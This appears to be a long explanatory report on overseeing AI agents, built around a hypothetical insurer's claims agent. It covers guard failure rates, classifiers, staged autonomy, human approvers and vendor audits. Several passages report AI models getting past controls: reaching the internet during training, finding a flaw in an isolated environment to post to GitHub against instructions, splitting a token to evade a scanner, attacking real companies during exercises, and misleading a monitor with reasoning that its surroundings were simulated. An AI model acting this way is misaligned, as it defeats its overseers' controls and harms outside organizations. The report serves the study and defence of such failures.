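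These changes did not prevent another failure. On September 20, a model under test found a way to reach the internet, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's technical report, adds that a later review found other attempts the monitoring had missed. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

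OpenAI's models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). Monitoring automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports. The company also built a central halt system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

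A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. A job must request each new stretch of output from the model, and the software that handles these requests first checks whether the job still has permission to run. Once someone stops the job, its requests start failing within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up on every request. If the halt system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests (engineers call this failing closed), whereas in September a broken shutdown had left the model running.

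The insurer's agent settles a claim about every two minutes, so it would settle at most one more claim if a halt took 35 seconds, and about 70 if it took two and a half hours. Slow detection is worse. AISI needed three days to discover its July incident, and in that time the insurer's agent would settle 2,000 claims. The insurer also needs a way to halt the agent that doesn't depend on the vendor, such as a switch that revokes the agent's access to the payment system.

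### How much a guard helps

When a guard checks a model's decisions, harm occurs only if the model fails and the guard then misses the failure:

system failure rate = model failure rate × chance that the guard misses, given that the model has failed

Suppose the agent makes a serious error on one claim in 1,000, and the guard misses 5% of those errors. The share of claims with a serious error that gets past the guard is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. At 20,000 claims a month, the insurer would then have one such error a month instead of the twenty it would have without the guard.

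The miss rate in this formula applies only to cases where the model has already failed, which may be unusually hard for the guard too. A well-forged repair quote could deceive both an agent and a guard built on similar language models. Let *s* be the share of the agent's errors that fall into such a shared blind spot, where the guard misses everything, and suppose it still misses 5% of the rest:

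overall miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05

If *s* is 58%, the overall miss rate is about 60%. The combined failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.6, or about one in 1,700, which gives the insurer twelve serious errors a month. A test made up only of errors outside the blind spot would still give the guard a miss rate of 5%.

Adding more guards runs into the same difficulty. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some situations are hard for every component and no feasible test can establish that the failures are independent. They still think that diverse components usually make a system more reliable, and that testing can support modest confidence in independence.

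Measuring the miss rate is slow because it requires real failures. By the rule of three, the guard would have to catch 60 errors out of 60 for the insurer to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%. At twenty serious errors a month, this would take three months, and someone would have to find every error independently of the guard. Staff could plant errors in test files to get results sooner, but this would test the guard only on errors they had thought of.

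### Measured performance of classifiers

Many guards for language models are classifiers, models trained to sort inputs, outputs or actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a pair that checked what users typed and what the model wrote. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to extract forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. Human attackers who could keep adapting had more success, and four participants in a public contest in February 2025 got past all eight levels.

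Classifiers that check an agent's actions are closer to what the insurer needs. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports results for one that reviews a coding agent's actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the system, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for real cases could be from about 8% to 30%. The higher figure for real cases is also a reason to be careful with results from artificial ones.

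If a guard for claims performed as well, it would catch about 17 of the insurer's 20 serious errors a month, leaving about three. If it checked one decision per claim, it would also raise about 80 false alarms a month, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. If the agent took ten actions on each claim and the guard checked them all, there would be about 800 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

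A correct warning does not help if the person reviewing it dismisses it. Anthropic uses automated tools to look for flaws in the environments where it trains models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

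OpenAI has also tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of real incidents in which a model it used internally had taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and the company judged all the remaining misses low in severity. In one of them, the model had explored other live machines without a good reason and had tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. An insurer might rate the severity higher if its agent opened unrelated customers' files in the same way.

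Anthropic tested several safeguards on three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. The classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this was a fairly easy test. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic found that the monitor accepted this and concluded that there was no real harm.

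The monitor's mistake is an example of a shared blind spot, which the monitor acquired by reading the model's argument. The insurer could reduce this risk by giving its guard the policy, the documents and the proposed decision, but not the agent's explanation. This would not protect against a forged document, because both the guard and the agent would still read it.

### Guards that have to perceive the world

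A guard can apply a correct rule to an incorrect description of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, as something else, and as a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. Even a perfect rule against driving into pedestrians would have relied on this faulty description.

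One option is a guard that detects less but doesn't use machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers can verify it more easily, but it protects against fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and braking is not the right response to all of them. A simple guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box.

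Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions, with a detector that selects the right one. This could work quite well for the insurer. When a customer says a storm damaged their roof, an ordinary program could look up the nearby wind speed on that date. For a burst pipe, it could check that a registered plumber issued the invoice. Neither check can distinguish storm damage from neglect in a photograph, and the weather check would wrongly flag some claims for damage from local gusts. But the checks use evidence different from the agent's, so they are less likely to fail on the same claims as the agent.

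### Harm from permitted steps, and tasks too open to specify

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that are each within its limits. Suppose an insurer's agent has to settle a $12,000 repair but can pay at most $5,000 at a time. It might make three payments of $4,000 to complete the task, without intending to evade the cap. The insurer can close this gap by capping the total for each claim, but it would then have to consider what happens if the agent opens a second claim for the same repair.

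Designers can't list every harmful combination of actions in advance, because an agent with ten permitted actions can arrange them in 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty steps. The guard must have a record of what the agent has done and a way to judge the sequence as a whole. OpenAI's automated investigators, for example, examine the full sequence of a model's activity. Judging the sequence usually requires another AI model, which will fail to catch some harmful sequences and may miss the same problems as the agent's own model.

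Other harms are difficult to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a system can tolerate faults only if its designers have defined its requirements well enough to recognize an error. The insurer can state precisely that no payment may exceed the policy limit, but it can't define a fair settlement as precisely, and its own handlers would disagree about some cases. A guard instructed to block unfair settlements would have to interpret "unfair", and nobody could fully explain how it did so.

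Narrowing the task helps, because it lets designers anticipate more of what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system for medical advice doesn't need to query its underlying model about chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests entirely. But a narrower system does less of the work. If only 12,000 of the insurer's 20,000 monthly claims fit a domain narrow enough to guard well, people still have to settle the other 8,000. An assistant that staff can ask to do anything on a computer is harder to confine, since almost any useful action is harmful in some circumstances.

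### An envelope that nobody checked

Anthropic tested its guards on three incidents and later found a fourth. In all four, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. That limit did not exist, because a configuration error had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic says that neither company knew.

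In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four separate runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained data from its systems. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 real systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organization's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

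This last incident was the earliest, in January 2026, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic contacted two of the first three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The company acknowledged in its August account that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment.

Anthropic first interpreted the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It later placed more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. The operational and alignment problems both contributed, and they were connected. The configuration error removed the barrier, while the false assurance that there was no internet access made it easier for a model to treat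 real systems as part of the exercise. In terms of the guard formula, the model was more likely to fail in the cases where nothing was in place to stop it.

To find out how far the problem extended, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although the same bad arguments that misled Anthropic's other monitor could in principle also mislead a reviewer built on Claude. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide access to investigate.

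Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and inside a second barrier if possible, and to confirm that the exercise can be solved within its limits. It recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone has left a connection open.

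The insurer can check its own limits with little effort. A staff member could use the agent's credentials and a test account to try to make a payment of $5,001, change a customer's bank details and connect to an outside website. All three attempts should fail. The staff member should then trigger the halt and time how long the agent takes to stop. The insurer needs to repeat these checks whenever it or the vendor changes the agent, the payment software or the network, because any such change could remove a limit without causing a visible error.

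## Granting autonomy in stages

The insurer can give the agent very little freedom at first and let it do more without approval as its record grows, rather than settling every claim by hand or letting the agent settle all 20,000 a month. This approach, called staged autonomy, limits the damage from early mistakes, and a good record gives managers a reason to allow the next step. Both advantages depend on people noticing the agent's mistakes.

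### The ladder

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Ladders for AI agents usually have fewer steps. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, starts with an agent that only suggests actions. The agent then acts with prior approval, later with review afterwards, and eventually alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) puts a period of pure observation before the first step. Combined and applied to the insurer, the stages look like this:

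| Stage | What the agent does | What the handlers do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides each claim, with no effect | Settle the claim without seeing the agent's decision |
| Recommendation | Proposes a decision | Decide, and make the payment or refusal themselves |
| Action after approval | Prepares the payment or refusal | Approve or reject it before it takes effect |
| Action with later review | Pays or refuses | Check a sample afterwards |
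| Acting alone | Pays or refuses | Deal with exceptions and watch the overall figures |

Silent running gives the cleanest comparison, because the handlers make their decisions without knowing the agent's. When the decisions differ, a senior handler can judge which is right without knowing which one the agent made. Once handlers see a recommendation, it may sway them, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the agent was correct. But silent running can't show how customers respond to the agent's decisions, or whether the agent uses the payment system properly.

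A more capable agent doesn't have to be given more autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability, and that an agent with excellent test scores can still be required to consult its user before every action. If the vendor releases a better model, the insurer can use its more accurate recommendations and keep the approvals in place.

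### What a promotion rule contains

A sound promotion rule states how much harm the insurer will accept at the next stage, how long a clean record the agent needs first, who approves the change, and what sends the agent back to an earlier stage. Managers should write the rule before the agent starts work, because almost any threshold will look too strict after a good first month.

An agent's record has to come from the same kind of work it would be authorized to do. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, since hundreds of successful service restarts don't establish that an agent can safely replace a system's credentials. The insurer's agent could likewise make 10,000 sound payments for water damage and still be bad at judging which fire claims to refuse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous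 AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes analysis from action, since evidence that an agent analyzes a problem well doesn't show that it can act on its analysis unsupervised. Under that scheme, a change needs new evidence if it would allow even one consequential request that the old limits blocked, so raising a payment cap would count as a promotion.

Approval rates can be a misleading measure of success. Jarmak cites one practitioner's proposal to promote an agent once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and finds no measurement to support that number. At the insurer, the other 5% would be 1,000 claims a month. The record should also include what handlers changed, because correcting a spelling mistake matters much less than correcting the payee's bank account. If the insurer leaves out proposals that handlers rejected or never got to, the agent will look better than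 it is.

*The Digital Apprentice* requires evidence that an agent is competent at a particular skill, and a recorded authorization from a person, before each promotion. The insurer might have its chief risk officer authorize promotions, since a claims manager whose budget improves with each one has a reason to approve them too readily.

Demotion should be quicker and easier than promotion. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, any team member can demote the AI without formal approval, and a critical error or a shortage of people to check its work triggers demotion immediately. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically when a model upgrade worsens results. Under such rules, an agent could move back and forth between two stages, so *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cooling-off period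 before a demoted agent can be promoted again.

Rules for granting autonomy in stages are mostly proposals. Jarmak describes the literature on accountability for agents as largely surveys, frameworks and position papers, with little measurement from real operations. Hardly anyone has checked whether organizations with such rules have fewer serious failures, though it is plausible that they do.

### What a higher payment cap requires

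Suppose the insurer will tolerate up to $40,000 a month in wrongful payments and, to be cautious, assumes that every serious error costs the full amount of the payment cap. The highest error rate it can accept is then:

acceptable error rate = tolerated monthly loss ÷ (claims per month × cap)

With a $5,000 cap, the acceptable error rate is $40,000 ÷ (20,000 × $5,000), or one in 2,500. By the rule of three, showing that the actual rate is no higher than this takes 7,500 claims without an error. Raising the cap tenfold makes each error up to ten times as expensive, so the acceptable error rate falls to a tenth and ten times as many error-free claims are needed.

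| Payment cap | Acceptable error rate | Clean claims needed | Time the agent takes to settle them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | 11 days |
| $50,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | Nearly four months |
| $500,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 750,000 | Just over three years |

Handlers would have to check every one of those claims, which would keep about twenty people busy full time.

The vendor may not keep the model in service for that long. If it replaces the model every four months, no version settles more than 80,000 claims, and a perfect record of that length shows only that the error rate is below about one in 27,000. The agent would qualify for the $50,000 cap roughly a week before the vendor replaced it and would never qualify for the $500,000 cap. The insurer could give the new version some credit for the old one's record, but newer models sometimes behave worse, as AISI found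 with GPT-6 Astra. It could also pay the vendor to keep each version running longer, but it would then have to go without improvements.

Settling more claims each month would not help the insurer establish a given limit on monthly errors any sooner. After *T* months without a serious error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent averages fewer than 3/*T* serious errors a month at its current volume. Doubling that volume would build the agent's record twice as fast but also give it twice as many chances to make an expensive mistake. Pooling records with other insurers helps because their claims add to the record without adding to this insurer's losses.

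All of this assumes that the agent's performance on small claims predicts its performance on large ones. Assessing a burst pipe takes different judgment from assessing a gutted house, so while the agent settles small claims, the insurer should also record its decisions on large ones without acting on them. This produces more relevant evidence, but more slowly, because large claims are rarer.

### Driverless-car permits

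California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. Like the insurer's ladder, the permits let a company remove human supervision one step at a time. The state granted its first deployment permits on weaker evidence than the 275 million miles of driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated, long before any company had driven that far, but it kept the power to move a company back a step.

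The department used that power in October 2023. Another vehicle had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a car operated by the company Cruise then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it continue testing with safety drivers. It also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which matters because a regulator, like an insurer's risk officer, can demote a system only for failures it learns about.

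The car permits have an advantage over the insurer's rule because the body that grants them does not profit from them. An insurer could approximate this independence by giving its internal auditors a veto.

### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages for the company's models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

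Moving a model from research to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, the company relies more on the model's alignment, along with classifiers and monitoring. Before this step, it tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Before public release, it runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews monitoring warnings from the period of staff use.

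OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which this process led to a reduction in a model's autonomy. The company had given some staff monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment, then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model got past the scanner by splitting the token and reassembling it later.

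The tests before deployment had missed this kind of behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. Demotion should work this way, although OpenAI itself judged whether its fixes had worked.

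Demotion could not undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the model's technique, and six later record-setting entries referred to it. In this case, the model leaked a useful trick for training a small language model. If the insurer's agent published customers' medical details in the same way, revoking its permissions afterwards would not make those details private again.

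### People as approvers

The middle stages of the ladder depend on people catching the agent's errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves human operators to watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does, two jobs they do badly. Attention lapses within about half an hour if little happens, and skills fade without practice. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, and Jarmak cautions that applying her argument to reviewing AI-written code is only an analogy.

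Any demotion rule assumes that people can take the work back from the agent, but they may lose the skill to do it. After two years of approving the agent's decisions, some handlers will be out of practice at valuing a collapsed ceiling, and newer ones may never have learned. To keep them in practice, the insurer could have its handlers settle a few hundred randomly chosen claims a month from scratch, which would also provide new comparisons with the agent.

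People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when they should question it. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking was easier or more was at stake. In a study of 199 people by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), making people think before accepting an answer reduced overreliance, which explanations had failed to do. These findings suggest that showing the repair quote beside the policy clause would help more than another reminder to be careful. But the people in these studies were reviewing suggestions, and researchers have seldom tested whether the findings apply to agents that take long series of actions.

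People asked to approve many small actions can also eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and describes it among programmers who use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

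Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier checking the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Requiring human approval after an automated check may therefore add much less protection than an organization assumes.

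Anthropic was promoting the classifier as an alternative to human approval, and the test probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

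People seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but a rejection rate that high means many users are reading the plans. The insurer would do well to ask handlers for one judgment on each completed claim and let software control the database lookups along the way.

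If the insurer's claims handlers performed like Anthropic's testers, they would catch fewer than three of the agent's 20 serious errors a month. But they have ten minutes per file and might do far better. Before treating approval as a safeguard, the insurer should measure how many errors they catch by adding known errors to the approval queue.

### How much freedom users give agents

Many users give their agents more autonomy without following any rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

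Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may be right, and the change resembles the move from prior approval to later review. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many serious errors users missed. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

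A study of agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Checking each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The study covers only one company's models, relies on Claude to classify the data, and can't detect reviews that took place outside the recorded interactions.

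People also loosen the limits that organizations set because it is convenient. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The insurer can avoid this by letting only its named approver change the agent's settings.

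The pattern extends beyond programmers. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. About 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it. These are managers' impressions, and letting a system act within set rules without review can be reasonable if someone chose the rules carefully.

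### Staging with more capable agents

An agent's clean record with little power may be weak evidence of how it will behave with more. While the insurer's cap is $5,000, a fraud ring has only a modest reason to study how the agent reads repair quotes. At $50,000 the same research pays ten times as much, so the error rate could rise after the cap is raised. Some agents also behave well only because they haven't managed to misbehave, as with the OpenAI models that gave up on leaving their test environment before a more persistent model found a way out. An agent that behaves well only while people are checking it would look excellent until the stage at which they stop checking.

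Reviewers have to understand what they approve. If the agent starts estimating structural damage with engineering calculations that the handlers can't follow, their approval shows only that the answer looked plausible. Jarmak suggests testing comprehension before each promotion, for example by asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect and to find the evidence behind it. Alternatively, a weaker AI model can monitor the stronger one and send suspicious cases to people. Jarmak cites experiments by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending people only the flagged cases raised detection by about 15%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Those experiments used staged misbehavior, and the method is still limited by how well people can judge the cases they receive.

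Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. The payments company Stripe reportedly merges more than 1,300 code changes a week from its agents and still requires human review, though Jarmak notes that this number doesn't measure how thorough the reviews are. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If the insurer tripled its agent's workload, reviewing every claim would take about sixty people instead of twenty. Managers who have just bought an agent to reduce costs will not want to hire the extra reviewers, so reviews will probably get shorter.

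Commercial pressure also pushes organizations to move faster. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 87% of managers said that AI projects needed faster authorization to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also thought their controls should be more effective. Developers face this pressure too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. It also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI has since accepted some delay, and after the September 2026 escape it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

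### Limiting harm while learning

Staging is still worth doing when the record proves little, because it limits the damage from unforeseen faults. Suppose a flaw makes the agent wrongly refuse one claim in 20. If the insurer starts the agent on 200 claims a month, the flaw will almost certainly appear in the first month and harm about ten customers. At full volume, it would harm 1,000 in that month. Staging protects less against rare faults. An error that affects one claim in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of occurring among the first 200, so the insurer will probably encounter it after several promotions, when the agent handles far more claims.

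OpenAI defends its own approach similarly, saying that limited, monitored access let it find and address the long-running model's faults before more people could use it. Releasing the model to the public all at once could have exposed the same behavior with much greater harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technology where some failures are tolerable, but not where a failure would be irreversible or otherwise disastrous. Jarmak applies a similar idea to individual actions, recommending a permanent approval floor, which is a set of actions that always require a person's consent, however good the agent's record becomes. The insurer could put any payment above $50,000 in this set. Building a clean record long enough to justify a $500,000 cap would take longer than the lifetimes of nine successive versions of the model. But if ten homes a month need rebuilding,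 a senior handler could spend a full day on each claim and use only about half of their working time.

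## Vendor documents, certificates and outside audits

Rechecking settled claims gives the insurer evidence about its own agent, but it won't show who at the vendor can read customers' files or what the developer found when it tested the model for dangerous behavior. For that information, the insurer relies on attestations, which are statements by a vendor or auditor that a system or process has some property.

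No buyer could examine everything alone. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a trial review in which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, assessed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. If 10,000 business customers each asked that many questions, a developer would have to answer more than 700,000.

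A vendor that let every customer evaluate its system would have to show all of them material that could help a competitor or someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing such material to a few outside evaluators and having them publish their conclusions. A good evaluator can also do the work once for everyone, and most insurers employ nobody who could do it.

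### What each document covers

An attestation may cover a process, such as how the vendor decides who may read customers' files, or a property of the model, such as how often it misreads a policy. The difference matters because a vendor with excellent processes can still sell an inaccurate agent.

| Document | Who attests | What they examine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The model, with full access | Properties of the model in the developer's own tests |
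| EU model documentation | The developer | Its own records | Facts about the model and how the developer made it |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Records of the vendor's controls | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Management documents, interviews and sample records | Process |
| Contract warranty | The vendor | Nothing in particular, since it is a promise | Whatever the contract specifies |
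| Risk report | The developer | The model, its safeguards and past incidents | Both process and properties, for catastrophic risks |
| Outside review | An evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Usually, whether the developer's argument holds up |

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The people who wrote the card had full access to the model, but the developer chooses the tests and grades its own results. The card also covers only the model, and the vendor of the insurer's agent has added instructions, databases and payment tools that the developer never tested.

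The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this information and specifies which items go to regulators and which go to the companies building products. The insurer doesn't build products on the model, so it may have to ask its vendor for the relevant parts.

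In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The firm might pick 25 employees who left the vendor and check that someone closed their accounts on time, but it would not check whether the agent refuses valid claims.

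A SOC 2 report can leave out the vendor's own suppliers, so if the vendor rents its model from a developer, the insurer may need the developer's report as well. Most SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to operate, and the auditor assumes in giving an opinion that the customer operates them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It requires the organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. A certification body reviews the organization's documents, visits to see whether staff follow them, and returns for yearly checks until the certificate expires after three years. A vendor that replaces its model every four months would use nine versions in that time. Two vendors could both deserve the certificate even if one's agent made ten times as many errors as the other's. The rules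 for certification bodies forbid a company from implying that such a certificate covers its product.

A warranty can give the insurer money or leverage, but it isn't evidence that the system works. Standard software terms often disclaim accuracy and limit damages to a year's fees. If the insurer pays $30,000 a month, the vendor would owe at most $360,000, while the insurer would lose $1.3 million if fraudsters drained the agent's payment cap in a single day. The insurer could ask for narrower promises that may be worth more, such as 30 days' notice of any change to the model and the right to see audit reports in full.

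### How much an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions can only be as good as the access behind them. For the claims agent, the levels would look like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit claims and see the decisions |
| Documents | Also read test results, training records and incident logs |
| Partial internals | Also see some of the model's activations, or retrain it through a restricted interface |
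| Full internals | Also examine the weights and run any experiment on them |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs faces the same limits as the insurer's own testers. The developer's documents, if accurate, may show that it skipped a test or found a problem. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for properties that its behavior doesn't reveal, though the methods for doing so are still immature.

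Many rules seem to depend on more access than auditors get. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they compared the access implied by the evidence it accepts with the best access that outside evaluators routinely had, and they call the difference the audit gap. All seven instruments they analyzed most closely had a gap for at least one kind of claim. The gap was smallest for Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly concerns narrow properties that an auditor can test from outputs. It was widest for California's SB-53, which covers catastrophic capabilities. An earlier California bill would have required outside parties to determine whether a model was safe, but the governor vetoed it and SB-53 dropped that requirement.

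Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can repeat the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A vendor's claim that its model has no hidden objectives is fragile if the only evidence is test results, however many tests the vendor ran.

Their estimate of what evaluators can see is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, and at least one developer has since gone further. 春夏冬 explains that Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into tiers. Anthropic decides what evaluators in the lowest tier see and must approve what they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain categories of information. Since October 2026, six METR staff have been in the top tier, with company hardware, office space and roughly the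 same access as Anthropic's own risk team.

Even this access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, unless specifically approved, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors might accidentally leak architectural details. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it can redact. METR can state publicly how much access it had, and the public would have to rely on METR to learn that Anthropic had removed something important.

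### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Developers' risk reports contain much more argument than system cards do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July 15 and focuses on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model uses its access to an organization's systems to make a catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

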